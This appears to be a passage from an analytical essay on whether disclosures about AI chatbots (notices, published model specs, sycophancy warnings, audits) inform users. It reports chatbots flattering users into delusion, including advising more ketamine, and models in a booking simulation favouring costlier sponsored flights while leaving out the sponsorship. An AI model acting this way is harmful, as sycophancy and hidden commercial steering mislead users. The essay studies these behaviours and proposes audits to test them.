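General advertising law covers some of what the chatbot laws leave out. As Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, the US Federal Trade Commission considers it deceptive to present a ranking as objective when it depends on payment. The owner of the relationship app in the earlier example might therefore have to disclose the commission on counselling. In New York, if the app counted as a companion, the owner would also have to tell the user that she was not talking to a human. None of the rules described here would require anyone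 to tell her that the developer trained the model on users' ratings.

### What companies publish

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. The constitution describes how the company wants Claude to behave and why, and which considerations should usually come first when they conflict. It discourages flattery and tells Claude not to foster reliance that users would not want on reflection. It also acknowledges that Anthropic depends on Claude for its commercial success and that imperfect training may produce a model that does not fit the description.

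OpenAI's Model Spec plays a similar role. It tells models to avoid sycophancy and not to steer users towards an agenda of their own.

These documents reveal more about a developer's aims than any notice in the trials. They leave out how much signals such as users' ratings and accuracy each counted in training, how often the finished model does what the document discourages, and what a particular deployer has written in the system prompt. Someone who reads that a chatbot should not flatter her may trust its praise more, much as people in Pataranutaporn's experiment trusted a chatbot more after reading that it had caring motives.

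Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many users read either document. The number is probably small, since Anthropic's constitution alone takes more than an hour to read. In the advertising experiment by Tang and colleagues, only a handful of people clicked a link right below the chatbot's reply.

Both companies also publish advice about sycophancy, which is closer to a tendency warning. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) summarizes this advice. Anthropic lists situations where flattery is more likely, such as when users ask for validation, express a strong view, have a lot at stake emotionally or have been talking for a long time. It suggests that users try neutral wording, start a new conversation, check other sources and talk to someone they trust. OpenAI recommends custom instructions, which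 are requests that ChatGPT applies to every conversation. This advice gives users more to do than the banners in Ibrahim's trial did, but users have to find it first.

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. It announced that the ads would be labeled and appear below the answers, and that advertisers would not influence the answers. It also stated that it does not optimize ChatGPT for time spent. This is a direct statement about an optimization target, but users cannot verify it.

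If OpenAI keeps these promises, the label marks everything an advertiser has paid for. In the trial by Salvi and colleagues, by contrast, the "Sponsored" label marked only one book, though the chatbot also made the others sound dull. Even an accurate label would not disclose OpenAI's interest in longer conversations, which give it more chances to show advertisements. Nobody appears to have published measurements of how many ChatGPT users notice the labels or whether the labels change what they buy.

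### Reminders and lonely users

The reminder laws are based on the assumption that people become less attached to a chatbot when they remember that it is not human. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute this in a February 2026 opinion paper, arguing that reminders may do nothing for people who deliberately seek out a chatbot and may hurt some of them (summarized in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*).

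Their evidence best supports the claim that reminders may not work. Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots become attached even though they know they are talking to a chatbot, so a reminder gives them no new information. It could still help these users by interrupting a long session and prompting them to go to bed.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that reminding users a chatbot isn't human could harm them. They point to evidence that people confide in chatbots partly because a machine will not judge them or gossip about them. Confiding tends to make people feel closer, so a reminder that the listener is a machine might strengthen the attachment. Other research describes users who feel supported by a chatbot and saddened that it isn't human, and reminding an isolated person of this could make her feel more alone. In the most extreme case, Laestadius and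 Campos-Castillo suggest, a reminder might encourage someone to think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot, a wish that one young person expressed in a final message.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo base these predictions on related findings. None of the evidence they cite in the summary compares users who received reminders with similar users who did not, and one person's message can't show that a reminder contributed to a death. The trials of AI labels don't settle the question either, because their participants had no history with the chatbot and mostly discussed politics or a quarrel. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo call for research on when companies should send or pause reminders. A notice scheduled every three hours appears whether the user is asking for a recipe or describing her loneliness.

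### People who suspected flattery and carried on

Transcripts from two well-known cases show that two men kept spiralling into delusion after they came to suspect, on their own, that their chatbots were flattering them. A sycophancy warning would have given them roughly the same information. Chandra and colleagues describe one of the men, Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The other man, Allan Brooks, became convinced that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery.

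*The New York Times* reported that when Torres accused ChatGPT of lying to him, it replied that it had manipulated him and would now be truthful, and he believed that as well. The newspaper also reported that Brooks repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether his ideas were delusional, and it kept reassuring him. He gave up the belief after describing it to Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly false.

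Both men asked the chatbot they distrusted whether they should distrust it. If a chatbot tends to agree with its user, its confession may be more of the same agreement. Brooks's recovery fits Chandra's model, which predicts that independent information helps even a user who has been misled for a long time. But a second chatbot could also have flattered him, and one recovery does not show how often independent information helps.

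Case reports like these cannot show how well warnings work, because they leave out people who suspected flattery and stopped using the assistant before they spiralled. The Human Line Project, a support group, had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spiralling by the time Chandra and colleagues wrote, but that figure does not include the people who stopped in time or the total number of users. Torres and Brooks also became suspicious after their beliefs had formed, whereas a notice can appear before the first message. Nor can their transcripts show what either man would have believed without his suspicions. The cases do show that suspecting flattery is not always enough to stop a spiral.

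Noshin and colleagues studied a much larger and more ordinary group. They searched a Reddit forum about ChatGPT for 73 words related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from the second half of 2025. They read a selection closely and estimated how common each theme was by counting words associated with it, so their percentages are approximate.

Users found many ways to detect flattery. Some proposed bad business ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object. Others pretended to be someone else, asked the same question in two ways, or gave the same prompt to a competing model. Unlike a general warning, these tests give users evidence about the particular assistant they are using.

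Users who noticed flattery responded in very different ways. About 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions to reduce it. Some people rewrote their questions to hide which answer they wanted, switched to another model, or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. One learned to skip the compliments and read only what followed, which would deal with praise but not with a one-sided account of the facts. Another, whose confidence in a project came from ChatGPT's encouragement, abandoned it after learning that the encouragement was flattery. Whether that was a sensible correction or an overreaction depends on how good the project was.

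About 10% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or related habits, and about 9.5% expressed serious concern. Some users who were dealing with trauma or isolation described the chatbot's approval as real support, and a few credited it with saving their lives. Chandra and colleagues cite several studies with a similar split, in which some people who detected flattery became more sceptical and others accepted it. A tendency warning might have no effect on the second group, because they already know about the flattery and want it.

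Few people connected the flattery with the training objective. Explanations that mentioned reinforcement learning from human feedback made up about 0.05% of the discussion, or roughly 70 posts and comments. Many others thought OpenAI had designed the flattery to keep people subscribed. One user quoted a published system prompt instructing GPT-4o to match the user's tone. Detailed knowledge of how training rewards agreement seems to be rare even on a forum devoted to ChatGPT, although the word counts will have missed people who described it in other terms.

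Noshin and colleagues conclude that the companies' official advice is inadequate, since users had to develop further strategies of their own. Their data don't test this, because some users may never have read the advice, and nobody measured whether the users' own methods led to better decisions. The search terms also selected people who had already noticed something, so the study can't show how many users never notice.

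### Can a disclosure be true and complete?

An honest company may not know what its training has produced, as OpenAI showed when it released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. Disclosing what the developer rewarded would tell users more than disclosing what it intended, but the developer still has to test the finished model to learn how those rewards affected its behavior.

Wu and colleagues found that a model's instructions can also be a poor guide to its behaviour. They set up 23 language models as booking assistants for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The system prompt encouraged the models to favour those airlines but did not require it. Each model chose between two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. The researchers picked the sponsors at random and ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

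Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of customers whose messages suggested they were well off and to 49% of those who seemed poorer. A notice giving a single overall rate would have been wrong for both groups.

The researchers then told the models to act only in the customer's interest. Most became less likely to recommend the sponsored flight, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally became more likely to, often recommending it more than 90% of the time. A travel company using either model could still have truthfully said that it had told its assistant to put customers first.

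Disclosing the size of the commission might not have helped much either. When Wu and colleagues varied it between 1% and 20%, the models did not consistently favour the sponsor more as the commission rose. Many already recommended the sponsored flight so often that there was little room for an increase. A customer who judged the strength of the bias by the size of the commission would often have been wrong.

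In a second experiment, the customer asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. When models mentioned a sponsored alternative, they left out the sponsorship 65% of the time on average and the price 21% of the time. The researchers found no false statements about prices, journey times or stopovers. Like the truthful sycophant in Chandra's model, these assistants could mislead a customer by omission.

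The models that favoured sponsors least were not the most open about the sponsorship. Claude 4.5 Opus failed to mention it in 98% of these cases, compared with a little over a third for Grok 4.1 Fast. But Claude almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the customer wanted, while Grok nearly always did. A check that counted only disclosures would have missed this difference and ranked Grok above Claude.

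These were simulations with instructions that the researchers wrote, so they do not show that any travel company behaves this way. Developers have since released newer versions of these models. The experiments show that a deployer can't rely on the assistant to reveal a commercial interest. A deployer could also order the assistant to deny the interest, as Greubel's team did with their bank chatbot, or publish a milder version of the instructions than the one the assistant receives.

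### What audited disclosure would involve

A law that made disclosures binding would first have to divide the responsibility for them. The developer of the model behind the relationship app knows that it used ratings in training, but not that the app's owner tells the chatbot to recommend counselling. The owner knows about the instruction and the commission but may know little about the training. Each would have to certify its own part, and someone would have to combine the parts in a notice short enough to read.

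An outsider would then need to check these statements. California's SB 1119 already requires similar checks for child safety. Larger companies must have an independent audit by 2029 and every two years after that. The auditor must have no financial interest in the company, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all reasonably necessary documents and certify the findings under penalty of perjury. A law could apply the same rules to statements about training signals, system prompts and payments.

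Some parts of the act would work less well for disclosure. The public sees only a high-level summary of each audit. A company needs an extra audit before a major update only if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. A deployer can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, as OpenAI did during its 2025 repair. An audit every two years would miss most such changes unless the company had to keep a dated record of every prompt and the auditor could compare that record with the live product.

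Documents would also not be enough, given how GPT-5.1 responded to an instruction to put customers first, so the auditor would have to test behaviour, using a method like the flight experiment's. Suppose the auditor sends 1,000 booking requests to an assistant and makes one airline a sponsor in a random half of them. If the assistant recommends that airline 50% of the time without sponsorship and 80% of the time with it, sponsorship has added 30 percentage points, give or take about 6. To test for flattery, the auditor could describe the same quarrel from each side in separate conversations and count how often the chatbot tells both people they were right. The requests would have to come from ordinary-looking accounts, so that the company could not show the auditor a better-behaved version.

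A notice could include the results directly, for example, "In independent tests, this assistant recommended sponsored flights 30 percentage points more often than the same flights without sponsorship." Users would learn the direction and rough size of the bias, which they would not learn from a company's account of its own intentions. The notice might also work better if it came from the auditor, since advisees in Sah's experiments found it easier to refuse bad advice when a third party disclosed the conflict of interest.

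An audit can show that a notice is accurate, but not that it helps anyone. SB 1119 goes a little further by requiring companies to test, from 2028, whether representative groups of children and parents can find and use its safety features. Testing disclosures the same way would at least show how many people notice and understand them. To learn whether users then follow bad advice less often, a company would have to withhold the notice from some of them at random, which a law requiring the notice for everyone would forbid. Legislators could allow such a test by phasing in the notice and having users randomly assigned to see it earlier or later.
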